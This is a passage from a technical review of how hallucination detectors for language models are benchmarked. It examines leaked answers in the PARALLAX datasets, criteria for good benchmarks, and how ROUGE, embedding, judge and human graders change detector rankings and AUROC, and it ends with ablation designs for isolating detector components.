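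| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 1.000 |

DetEval-1D and CLEval-1D are adapted from measures for finding text in images. DetEval-1D normally requires a prediction to cover at least 80 percent of the reference span, while CLEval-1D counts characters and deducts a little when spans are split or merged.

When the reference changes from text that most annotators marked to text that any annotator marked, exact-match F1 falls from 0.288 to 0.071 and Span Coverage F1 rises from 0.410 to 0.750, even though the human marks are the same. The rise is largely a result of how Span Coverage F1 is calculated, since the combined marks of about ten people will usually contain an eleventh person's.

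The columns for nested and partly overlapping spans matter more for rankings. Character F1 is slightly higher for partly overlapping spans than for nested ones (0.664 against 0.605), while Span Coverage F1 is much higher for nested spans (1.000 against 0.347). Changing the measure could therefore reverse the ranking of a detector that marks too little of each error and one that marks a slightly shifted region. This is an inference from spans marked by people, because the experiment included no detectors.

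The last column shows that the new measure, Span Coverage F1, can be perfect with little overlap between the predicted and reference spans. Belikova and Rykov kept a single character inside each reference span, which covered 3.1 percent of the marked characters on average. Span Coverage F1 was 1.000, while character F1 was 0.057. They therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 with a measure of overlap, such as character F1.

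### When the prompt contains the answer

A benchmark can also be too easy for reasons unrelated to hallucination. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on 11 other models. It argues that four of the datasets give away the answer.

The four benchmarks are HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a set of legal questions. All of them use what the paper calls teacher forcing. The model reads a ready-made answer instead of writing its own, and the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A probe on the model's activations could therefore get a high AUROC by learning to tell which answer matches the correct text in the prompt, without detecting any sign that a model was making something up.

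To measure how much the wording gives away, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control called TXTEMB, which never looks inside the model. It computes

cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer)),

where tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. If a detector doesn't beat TXTEMB by more than 0.05 AUROC, they suspect that it relies on the same differences in wording. The table shows the control and six of the methods.

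| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MedHallu | Legal | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXTEMB (control) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.77 | – |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.44 | – | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
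| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Contrastive activation addition compares a response's activations with the average difference in activations between correct and hallucinated answers. It scores a perfect 1.00 on two of the datasets but can't run on the last two, which lack the paired answers it needs. DRIFT, the paper's own detector, is a probe trained on how hidden states change between four of the model's upper layers. HaMI is an earlier trained detector that uses several sampled responses. Activation variance measures how much the hidden states differ between ten samples.

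Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that teacher forcing inflates AUROC by up to 0.43, and that most established detectors are close to chance without it. The consistent exceptions are DRIFT and SAPLMA, which both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench over the 12 models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. The SAPLMA in this test is a logistic regression on one layer, which is simpler than the small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell described.

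### How far the PARALLAX result reaches

The figure of 0.43 has little support. The paper doesn't derive it, and its one direct test gave a smaller effect. When DRIFT ran on freely generated answers to HaluEval questions, its AUROC fell by 0.34, from 0.96 to 0.62. The only similar number in the paper is a gain of 0.431 from combining several methods on MedHallu, which compares methods, not prompt formats. The drop of 0.34 may also overstate the leak's effect, because generating new answers changes the errors and their labels, and some of the new errors may be harder to detect.

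TXTEMB is also an unusual control because it needs the reference answer, which a detector in use wouldn't have. Its score of 0.98 on HaluEval shows that the wrong answers are worded differently from the right ones, but not that any particular detector exploited the difference. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. They fine-tuned a language model, Mistral-7B, to classify answers from the source, the question and the answer. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth. This suggests that HaluEval's synthetic errors are unusually easy to learn from text alone, even without the reference answer.

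Few established detectors seem to have benefited from the leak. Six of the 22 methods scored above 0.85 on HaluEval, but five were the paper's own and only HaMI came from earlier work. SAPLMA scored 0.54, and SelfCheckGPT scored below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu acknowledge that most of the older methods appear to fail on these datasets rather than exploit them. If these methods didn't use the leak, it can't explain the high scores in their original papers. Differences in models, data or implementation could.

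The results that survive the control depend heavily on HaluBench, which is mostly synthetic, although the paper describes it as freely generated. TXTEMB scores 0.77 on HaluBench, well above the roughly 0.50 that the paper gives for freely generated data. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HaluBench, reports that GPT-4o made the hallucinated answers for four of the benchmark's six sources by slightly changing correct ones. Of the 15,000 examples, 10,000 come from HaluEval and only 900 from RAGTruth.

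The overlap would also explain why a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench had an AUROC of 0.73, the highest of any transfer between two datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite this result as transfer within one type of data, although they classify HaluEval as teacher-forced and HaluBench as freely generated. A simpler explanation is that the two datasets share many examples, or at least contain errors made in the same way.

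RAGTruth is the only one of the six datasets that clearly consists of natural errors, and both surviving probes perform at chance on it. *PARALLAX* reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table gives 0.78 for activation variance. Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP, an untrained detector that uses attention and other internal signals, on RAGTruth's full test set of 2,700 responses. Its AUROC was 0.75 and 0.80 when two Llama 2 models processed their own responses, and 0.74 and 0.73 when they processed responses from all six models in the dataset. The results in *PARALLAX* therefore don't show the best that detectors using internal signals can do.

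Other numbers in the paper conflict too. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results but 0.89 in an appendix. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT beats TXTEMB by only 0.04, less than the paper's own margin of 0.05. The warning about HaluEval is sound, but the evidence doesn't establish the broader claim that such artifacts explain much of the field's progress.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* (2026) argues that reported performance also reflects information in the question alone, which doesn't generalise to other domains. For example, a detector may recognise difficult questions, which can also inflate a pooled AUROC. Checking for leaked answers wouldn't reveal this shortcut.

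### Seven criteria for a benchmark

Chen and colleagues propose seven properties that a good benchmark should have:

1. The hallucinations occur naturally in model output.
2. People have verified the test labels.
3. The task involves long source texts, such as retrieved documents.
4. The benchmark supplies training labels with realistic mistakes.
5. The errors include both contradictions and unsupported additions.
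6. The responses come from several models.
7. The examples cover several subject areas.

None of the 23 existing benchmarks they reviewed meets all seven criteria. HaluEval fails the first two, which they consider essential, and also lacks realistic training labels and responses from several models. FaithEval has human-verified labels but synthetic errors. The GPT-3 biographies used to test SelfCheckGPT meet only the first two criteria. RAGTruth and Dolly (NC), a small set of answers based on retrieved text, fail only the fourth criterion.

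None of the 23 benchmarks meets the fourth criterion, which matters only for detectors that learn from labels. Without it, RAGTruth and Dolly (NC) would pass. The criteria also ignore size, so Dolly (NC) does as well as RAGTruth despite having only 100 examples. The criteria are more useful as a checklist than as a ranking of benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues built their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, to meet all seven. It contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions from five datasets. The source texts average 9,300 characters, about seven times as long as those in RAGTruth's question-answering part, and the longest has 94,000. Annotators labelled each sentence, and the whole answer took the strictest of those labels. In one example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the right date and place, but the whole answer counts as hallucinated because it adds that there were over 50,000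 casualties, a number the source doesn't mention.

Human annotation is expensive, so Chen and colleagues selected questions on which errors seemed likely. They kept those where the largest model's answer had a ROUGE score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) below 0.1. They call the resulting errors organic because nobody altered the answers. In Belikova and Rykov's scheme, the same errors would count as induced because the prompts were selected for likely failure. The filter may also leave out subtle errors, where an answer closely matches the reference except for one wrong detail. Chen and colleagues checked the filter's effect by comparing detectors on answers with ROUGE scores below and above 0.01, and AUROC differed by at most about 0.05. But both groups scored below 0.1, so the check does not cover the answers that the filter removed.

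### The same detectors on four benchmarks

Chen and colleagues ran the same detectors on TRIVIA+ and three older benchmarks, which shows directly how much the choice of benchmark can affect the scores. The judge in this table is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to decide whether the source supports the answer. SelfCheckGPT appears twice, with samples from different models.

| Detector (AUROC) | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly (NC) | TRIVIA+ |
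|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini samples | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude samples | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Judge | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Judge with three worked examples | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.87 | – | 0.78 |

SelfCheckGPT with Claude samples scores 0.09 higher than the plain judge on HaluEval but 0.24 lower on RAGTruth. It scores slightly higher than the judge on Dolly (NC) and TRIVIA+. Comparing SelfCheckGPT's HaluEval score with the judge's RAGTruth score would put SelfCheckGPT ahead by 0.08, although the judge is far better when both are tested on RAGTruth. The fine-tuned model ranks first on HaluEval and RAGTruth but second on TRIVIA+.

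The ranking of detectors also depends on the measure. On TRIVIA+, the judge has a higher F1 than SelfCheckGPT with Claude samples (0.69 against 0.68) but a lower AUROC, partly because the judge answers only yes or no, so its AUROC reflects a single threshold.

F1 depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated, which differs between benchmarks. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with 160 of the 900 in the RAGTruth test data that Ravi and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues mainly compare F1 scores, and conclude that natural errors are much harder to detect than HaluEval's synthetic ones. The judge's F1 falls from 0.83 on HaluEval to 0.62 on RAGTruth. However, it catches 87 percent of hallucinations on HaluEval with a false alarm rate of about 24 percent, and 86 percent on RAGTruth with a rate of about 20 percent. If half of RAGTruth's answers were hallucinated and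 these rates stayed the same, its F1 there would also be about 0.83. Natural errors are clearly harder for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model, whose AUROC also falls, but not for this judge.

The base rate also makes it harder to interpret the finding that long texts are harder. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 is 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000, but the share of hallucinated answers falls from 40 to 28 percent. If the judge's recall and false alarm rate stayed at their overall values, that change alone would lower F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64, which is almost the whole difference. The other detectors lose up to 0.23 in F1, more than the base rate can easily explain, so long sources probably do make their task harder.

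Some detectors can't process the longest texts. ReDeEP ran out of memory on 14 to 22 percent of the TRIVIA+ test responses, depending on the model, even on a graphics processor with 95 gigabytes of memory. Chen and colleagues gave these responses a default score of 0.5. ReDeEP's AUROC fell from about 0.73 on RAGTruth to about 0.60 on TRIVIA+, but this drop reflects both weaker detection and the responses it couldn't score.

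The same detector can get very different scores on the same benchmark. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT was one of the better detectors on HaluEval, with an AUROC of 0.91. In those of Hussain and Kantarcioglu, its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The first group used three samples from GPT-4-mini or Claude, and the second used ten samples with Llama-3.3-70B and a different prompt format. Neither experiment isolates which of these differences caused the gap.

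## How correctness labels distort rankings

Two groups can run the same detector on the same answers and report different AUROCs if their graders mark different answers as wrong. Most tests of detectors use questions with short reference answers. A grader compares each of the model's answers with the reference, and the grader's verdicts become the correctness labels used to compute AUROC.

### Four kinds of grader

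The graders that need the least compute count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference, and F1 combines the two. Researchers pick a threshold for F1, often 0.3 or 0.5, and count any answer below it as a hallucination.

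*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that fails this test. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference is "1813". One word in twelve matches, so precision is 0.08, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15. When an answer of n words contains a one-word reference, F1 is 2/(n + 1), so with a threshold of 0.3 any such answer longer than five words fails. Wrong answers can also pass, as when the reference is "24 episodes" and the answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5.

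Other graders compare embeddings, using BERTScore or cosine similarity. They can recognise a paraphrase, but they also need a threshold, and their scores mostly reflect an answer's topic.

A judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. It can accept a correct answer that is paraphrased or written as a full sentence, and it usually needs no threshold.

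Human labels are the standard for testing the other three, but they depend on the instructions annotators receive. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, told annotators to judge only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and to ignore their own knowledge. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, let annotators look up claims that the reference didn't settle.

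Every grader also needs a rule for refusals. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, while the detector paper *CHORD* (2026) puts it in the same class as a correct answer. In one of Janiak and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 924 of 4,150 questions, so switching from one rule to the other would change 22 percent of the labels.

### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

To compare graders with people, Janiak and colleagues had three annotators label each of 200 answers by Mistral 7B to Natural Questions. The judge was GPT-4o mini. The table reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

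| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| Judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

These figures fit a sample with 70 hallucinated answers and 130 correct ones. Each grader caught 67 of the hallucinated answers, but ROUGE also rejected 100 of the correct ones, while the judge rejected 24.

The sample makes ROUGE look worse than it usually is, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately picked many answers on which the two graders disagreed. Measured against the judge's labels across all of Mistral's answers to three sets of questions, ROUGE had an average precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.97. It still rejected many answers that the judge accepted.

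Janiak and colleagues then tested six detectors with both sets of labels, on answers by Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the AUROCs for Mistral on Natural Questions, including a baseline that uses only answer length. Perplexity is based on the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations vary between sampled answers, and eRank and LogDet measure how widely its hidden states spread.

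| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Counting words beats all six detectors when ROUGE provides the correctness labels. Switching from ROUGE to judge labels moves semantic entropy from fourth to first among the detectors and drops perplexity from third to fifth.

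The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9 percent, is the relative drop for perplexity in this table. Perplexity's AUROC falls by 0.268, which Janiak and colleagues divide by the lower, judge-based value. Dividing by the original value, as is usual for a drop, gives 31 percent.

On Llama's answers, however, average AUROC rose by about 0.01 for perplexity and semantic entropy and by 0.07 for length-normalised entropy. Average losses were larger on Mistral's answers, where the shares marked correct by ROUGE and by the judge differed more. On Natural Questions, ROUGE marked only 7.8 percent of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0 percent correct. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, these shares were closer, at 20.9 and 35.8 percent, and perplexity's AUROC fell by 0.172 instead of 0.268.

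### Length is also a real signal

Answer length is still a useful signal with better labels, because wrong answers really did tend to be longer. With judge labels and example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy, 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.635 for perplexity. On Llama, average length reached 0.721, behind perplexity at 0.784 and semantic entropy at 0.773.

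Much of some detectors' accuracy may come from this pattern. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

Janiak and colleagues also varied the answer length that the prompt asked for. Accuracy was 70 percent when the prompt asked for the briefest possible answer and 60 percent when it asked for a detailed one. They interpret this as evidence that length contributes to hallucination, although a longer answer also contains more statements that the judge could mark as wrong. In the detailed condition, correct and incorrect answers had almost the same average length (196.9 and 197.1), so a length baseline would be of little use there. Such a baseline therefore works only when the prompt doesn't specify how long the answer should be.

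### When detector and grader share a bias

Santilli and colleagues show why a flawed grader can change the ranking of detectors as well as their scores. The argument has five steps:

1. A detector's true AUROC depends on which answers really are correct.
2. Benchmarks don't know this, so they use the grader's labels instead.
3. Suppose the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, among correct answers and among wrong ones. The mistakes then mix the two groups and pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same.
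4. Suppose instead that the grader tends to reject correct answers that a detector considers risky. That detector gains, because the labels now agree with its mistakes. A detector that considers the same answers safe loses.
5. Detectors normally don't see the grader's labels, and graders don't see the detector's scores. Any link between them must therefore come from something in the question or answer that affects both, such as length.

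For step 3, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1),

where a is the share of answers with the label "correct" that really are correct, and b is the share with the label "wrong" that really are wrong. Neither depends on the detector, so the order holds as long as a + b is more than 1.

An example shows the difference between random mistakes and a shared bias. Suppose a test has 100 correct answers (60 short, 40 long) and 100 wrong ones (40 short, 60 long). Detector A calls every long answer risky and every short one safe. Detector B ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. The grader marks all 100 wrong answers as wrong, but also marks 40 correct ones as wrong.

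| Labels | Detector A (length) | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Grader rejects 40 correct answers at random | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Grader rejects the 40 long correct answers | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Random labelling mistakes bring both scores closer to 0.5 and leave B ahead. If the grader makes the same number of mistakes by rejecting the long answers, B gets the same 0.71, but A rises to 0.86 and overtakes B.

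Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) independently draw the same distinction in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. They find that if each label flips with probability p, the measured AUROC is (1 − 2p) times the true value, plus p. This matches the formula above when correct and wrong answers are equally common. With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74.

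Random mistakes preserve the ranking only on average, so detectors can still be ranked incorrectly on a small test set. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15 percent of the TRIVIA+ test labels at random, the F1 scores of five detectors fell from 0.66–0.69 to 0.61–0.62, and the fine-tuned model moved from last place to first. The proof covers AUROC, not F1, but the result shows how easily noise can reorder detectors with similar scores.

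### The test of seven graders

To test whether shared bias affects real comparisons, Santilli and colleagues changed the grader and kept everything else fixed. They used seven graders, four sets of questions, four models with about 7 billion parameters each, and eight detection methods. Three graders were based on word overlap and two on embeddings. The other two, which the paper groups as judges, were AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether texts agree, and Qwen2.5-72B with a judging prompt.

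Negative sequence probability, one of the eight methods, is biased against long answers. It multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of error. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for a 5-token answer and 0.12 for a 20-token answer. The longer answer looks riskier, although its tokens are just as probable. ROUGE-L F1 shares this bias against long answers.

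The detectors' ranking changed with the grader. Negative sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed rank the most. Baselines that only counted tokens or characters were competitive under the word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under the judges.

To decide which ranking to trust, Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The two judges agreed most closely with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in the same order. These three graders also gave more stable rankings. Recall doesn't penalise long answers, but a model can score well on it by listing several answers, one of which is right.

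The length baselines ranked last, which seems to conflict with Janiak and colleagues' finding that length remained competitive under a judge. The prompts may explain the difference, because Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves less room for length to vary. How well length works as a detector may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the grader.

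Trained probes are an exception to step 5 because they learn from a grader's labels. If ROUGE supplies the labels for both training and testing, a probe can learn to predict ROUGE's mistakes, and the test will count those predictions as correct.

Researchers could also choose a grader that suits their method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each method ranked in the top three, first with an average over several judges and then with the grader most favourable to that method. The detector based on the least probable token ranked in the top three on 12.5 percent of datasets with the average and 50 percent with its most favourable grader. For the detector based on answer length, the share rose from 31 to 56 percent.

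### Where automatic metrics agree with people

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested a wider range of automatic metrics, some of which can serve as detectors or graders. They compared the metrics with existing labels on three sets of dialogue responses from the Begin benchmark and two subsets of HaluEval. Only the Begin results measure agreement with people, because people labelled those responses, whereas HaluEval's errors are synthetic and its labels come from how its makers built it.

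The table gives weighted F1, which is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue, and UniEval consistency is a trained model that scores factual agreement. Knowledge-BERTScore compares the response with its source, and Q² generates questions from the response and checks the answers against the source. The judge is GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4. The last row, calculated here for comparison, shows the score from labeling every response hallucinated.

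| Metric | Begin CMU | Begin TopicalChat | Begin Wikipedia | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Combination of the five | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
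| Flag everything | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The judge had the highest average, 0.74, and was the only single metric that never fell below 0.66. Critic's scores agreed with human judgments on all three Begin sets, which resemble its training data, but were close to chance on HaluEval.

Several detectors got respectable scores by flagging nearly every response as hallucinated. UniEval consistency flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 responses in Begin CMU and 3,804 of the 3,805 in Begin TopicalChat. It scored about 0.75 because more than 80 percent of these responses were hallucinated. On TopicalChat, flagging everything scores higher than the judge. Knowledge-BERTScore and the combination also flagged almost every response in these two sets, so their apparent agreement with people, and with each other, reflects the base rate of hallucination.

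Kulkarni and colleagues also ran the metrics on responses to TruthfulQA and a dialogue dataset called FaithDial, generated by 37 models with five decoding methods (ways of choosing the next token). Most metrics found fewer hallucinations when the decoding method favoured likely text than when it sampled at random. The metrics gave conflicting results on whether larger models hallucinate less. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their Knowledge-BERTScore results, while Critic and the judge gave them better scores. These responses had no human labels, so the experiment can show that the metrics conflict but not which one is right.

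### A judge needs the right criterion

Judges agree with people better than word overlap does, but only if the judges and the people use the same definition of an error. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 900 answers by three small models to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labelled all the answers for factual correctness, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

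Seven judges graded the same answers with two main prompts. The support prompt defines a hallucination as anything the reference doesn't support. The correctness prompt allows true additions and rejects only contradictions and false details. The table shows the kappa between the human labels and those of some graders.

| Grader | Llama answers | Gemma answers | Mistral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
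| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, support prompt | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, correctness prompt | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Entailment model, threshold 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

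With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 missed no hallucinations but rejected 144 of Mistral's correct answers, so its agreement with people was close to chance. Switching to the correctness prompt raised kappa to 0.62, which shows that the criterion caused the low agreement, not the model's ability. Adding more detailed instructions to the correctness prompt brought no consistent improvement. A weak judge can still fail with the right criterion: Llama 3 8B, using the correctness prompt, missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers.

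Giving a judge the wrong criterion can also bring back the length bias that judges are meant to remove. When Valjakka and colleagues cut the extra material from answers, the share of correct answers that the judge rejected under the support prompt fell from 52.9 to 23.2 percent. Answers with extra material are usually longer, so this prompt probably favours detectors that score longer answers as riskier. The study didn't test any detectors, so the size of that effect is unknown.

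Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments on TruthfulQA have this mismatch. The judge is instructed to label an answer as hallucinated if it agrees with the reference answers but contains more than they do. That rule is suitable for testing faithfulness but not factuality.

### When the judge grades its own kind

Judges have other biases too. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists sensitivity to the position and wordiness of answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds sensitivity to the prompt and to the judge's own knowledge. These biases affect rankings most when a detector shares them, which is likely if the detector and the judge are built on the same language model.

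Chen and colleagues measured this effect on TRIVIA+ by replacing the human test labels with a judge's labels, which were 74.9 percent accurate. The F1 of a detector that used the same judging prompt with three worked examples rose from 0.692 on the human labels to 0.929 on the judge's. SelfCheckGPT's F1 rose from 0.675 to 0.763, so the gap between the two detectors grew from 0.02 to 0.17, although neither had improved.

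Using a different model as the judge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because different models can make the same mistakes. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary and writing style could also affect both a judge and a detector that prompts a model for its confidence. These factors would be harder to notice than length.

### Checking the labels

The easiest check is to use a second grader, as Bouchard and colleagues do in their study of long answers. If the detectors keep their order when the grader changes, that is better evidence for the ranking than agreement between the graders, since two graders with the same support prompt may make the same mistakes.

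Ielanskyi and colleagues calculate AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, then average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of AUROC could reach 0.04, enough to reverse many published rankings. Using four judges roughly halved it. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes that differ between judges, but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Only human labels can reveal such a shared bias, and the sample has to show where the grader's mistakes fall. In the example of detectors A and B, the biased grader and the random grader both reject 40 percent of correct answers, so their overall agreement with people is identical. Splitting the correct answers by length shows the difference, because the biased grader rejects none of the 60 short answers and all 40 long ones, while the random grader rejects about 40 percent of each. The same check works for any factor that a detector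 might use.

Researchers can also use a human-labelled sample to correct a judge's estimate of a model's accuracy, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones. If half of the answers are correct, it will estimate the accuracy at 60 percent. A researcher who knows both rates can recover the true accuracy as (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. This corrects the overall accuracy but doesn't show which labels are wrong, so it can't fix a detector ranking distorted by the judge's bias.

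In tasks such as code generation and mathematics, a program can check the answer exactly, so the correctness labels don't depend on a judge's prompt or a similarity threshold. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend adding such tasks for this reason. However, a detector that finds faulty code may not be good at finding a false date in a biography.

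## Experimental designs that isolate one component

Reliable labels make it possible to measure the performance gap between two detectors, but not to explain it. Most published detectors differ in several components, so a higher AUROC doesn't show whether the decomposition, the unit scores or the aggregation caused the improvement. An ablation changes one component and measures the effect. The four main designs are suited to different questions.

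| Design | What the experimenter does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Runs the detector without one component | How much this detector loses without it |
| Replacement | Swaps one component for an alternative | Which option works better alongside the other components |
| Factorial | Runs every combination of options for two or more components | Whether the effect of one component depends on another |
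| Oracle | Supplies perfect output for one component, usually from people | How much a better version of this component could help |

### Removing a component

Removing a component cleanly is hard because the later steps need something in its place. HallDetect, for example, compares each claim in a response with chunks of the source document. As a baseline, Oukelmoun and colleagues used the same entailment model to compare the whole response with the whole document, and took one minus the entailment probability as the risk. The table shows the results on QAGS-CNN/DM, a set of news summaries with human labels. HallDetect has a range of scores because three different language models extracted the claims.

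| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response against whole document | 0.833 | 0.517 | 0.638 |
| HallDetect | 0.580–0.643 | 0.961–1.000 | 0.734–0.771 |

HallDetect had a higher F1 than the baseline in all 12 combinations of benchmark and claim extractor. But the baseline uses neither claims nor chunks, so the gain could come from either or both, as Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge. The baseline also ignores the probability of contradiction and lacks HallDetect's hard rule. That rule alone could explain HallDetect's higher recall and lower precision.

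Two more runs would separate the effect of splitting the response into claims from the effect of splitting the document into chunks. One would compare the whole response with the chunks, and the other would compare the claims with the whole document. All four versions would need the same scoring formula.

Removal results are also easy to misread. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector for text about images, video and audio. The detector splits the text into claims, several expert models vote on each claim, and a reasoning model gives the final verdict. On descriptions of images, the full detector had a macro-F1 of 83.0, compared with 75.0 without claim splitting and 77.6 without voting. Across all six tasks, removing claim splitting lowered the score by 6.6 to 7.9 points, and removing voting lowered it by 4.5 to 5.3. Yang and colleagues conclude that the quality of claim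 splitting is the main bottleneck.

Removing a component measures the harm of not having it, which doesn't show whether it is the bottleneck, the component whose improvement would help most. A car can't drive without wheels, but better wheels won't necessarily make it faster. On the image tasks, the decomposer covered 96 percent of the content of human reference claims, which leaves little room for improvement. Replacing the reasoning model, GPT-5.2, with the older GPT-4.1 lowered scores by 4.5 to 6.6 points, almost as much as removing decomposition. The reasoning model may therefore limit accuracy more than the decomposer does.

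### Replacing a component

Replacement swaps one part of a detector for an alternative and leaves the rest unchanged. Wanner and colleagues, for example, ran seven decomposers with the same verifier. The results are relative, so one option can beat another even if both are poor.

Replacing one component can also show where a detector's lead comes from. On image descriptions, OmniHallu scored 4.1 points higher than UNIHD, an earlier detector with similar steps. But OmniHallu used GPT-5.2 as its reasoning model, while UNIHD used GPT-4.1. When Yang and colleagues switched OmniHallu to GPT-4.1, its score fell to 78.4, slightly below UNIHD's 78.9. OmniHallu's lead on this task therefore came from the newer model, not the detector's design.

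### Crossing components to find interactions

Because the best decomposer can depend on the verifier, a factorial design tests every combination. With two decomposers and two verifiers there are four scores, and the interaction is a difference of differences:

interaction = (gain from the new decomposer with verifier 1) − (gain from the new decomposer with verifier 2).

An interaction of 0 means the new decomposer helps equally with both verifiers. The calculation gives the same number whichever component the experimenter treats as the cause.

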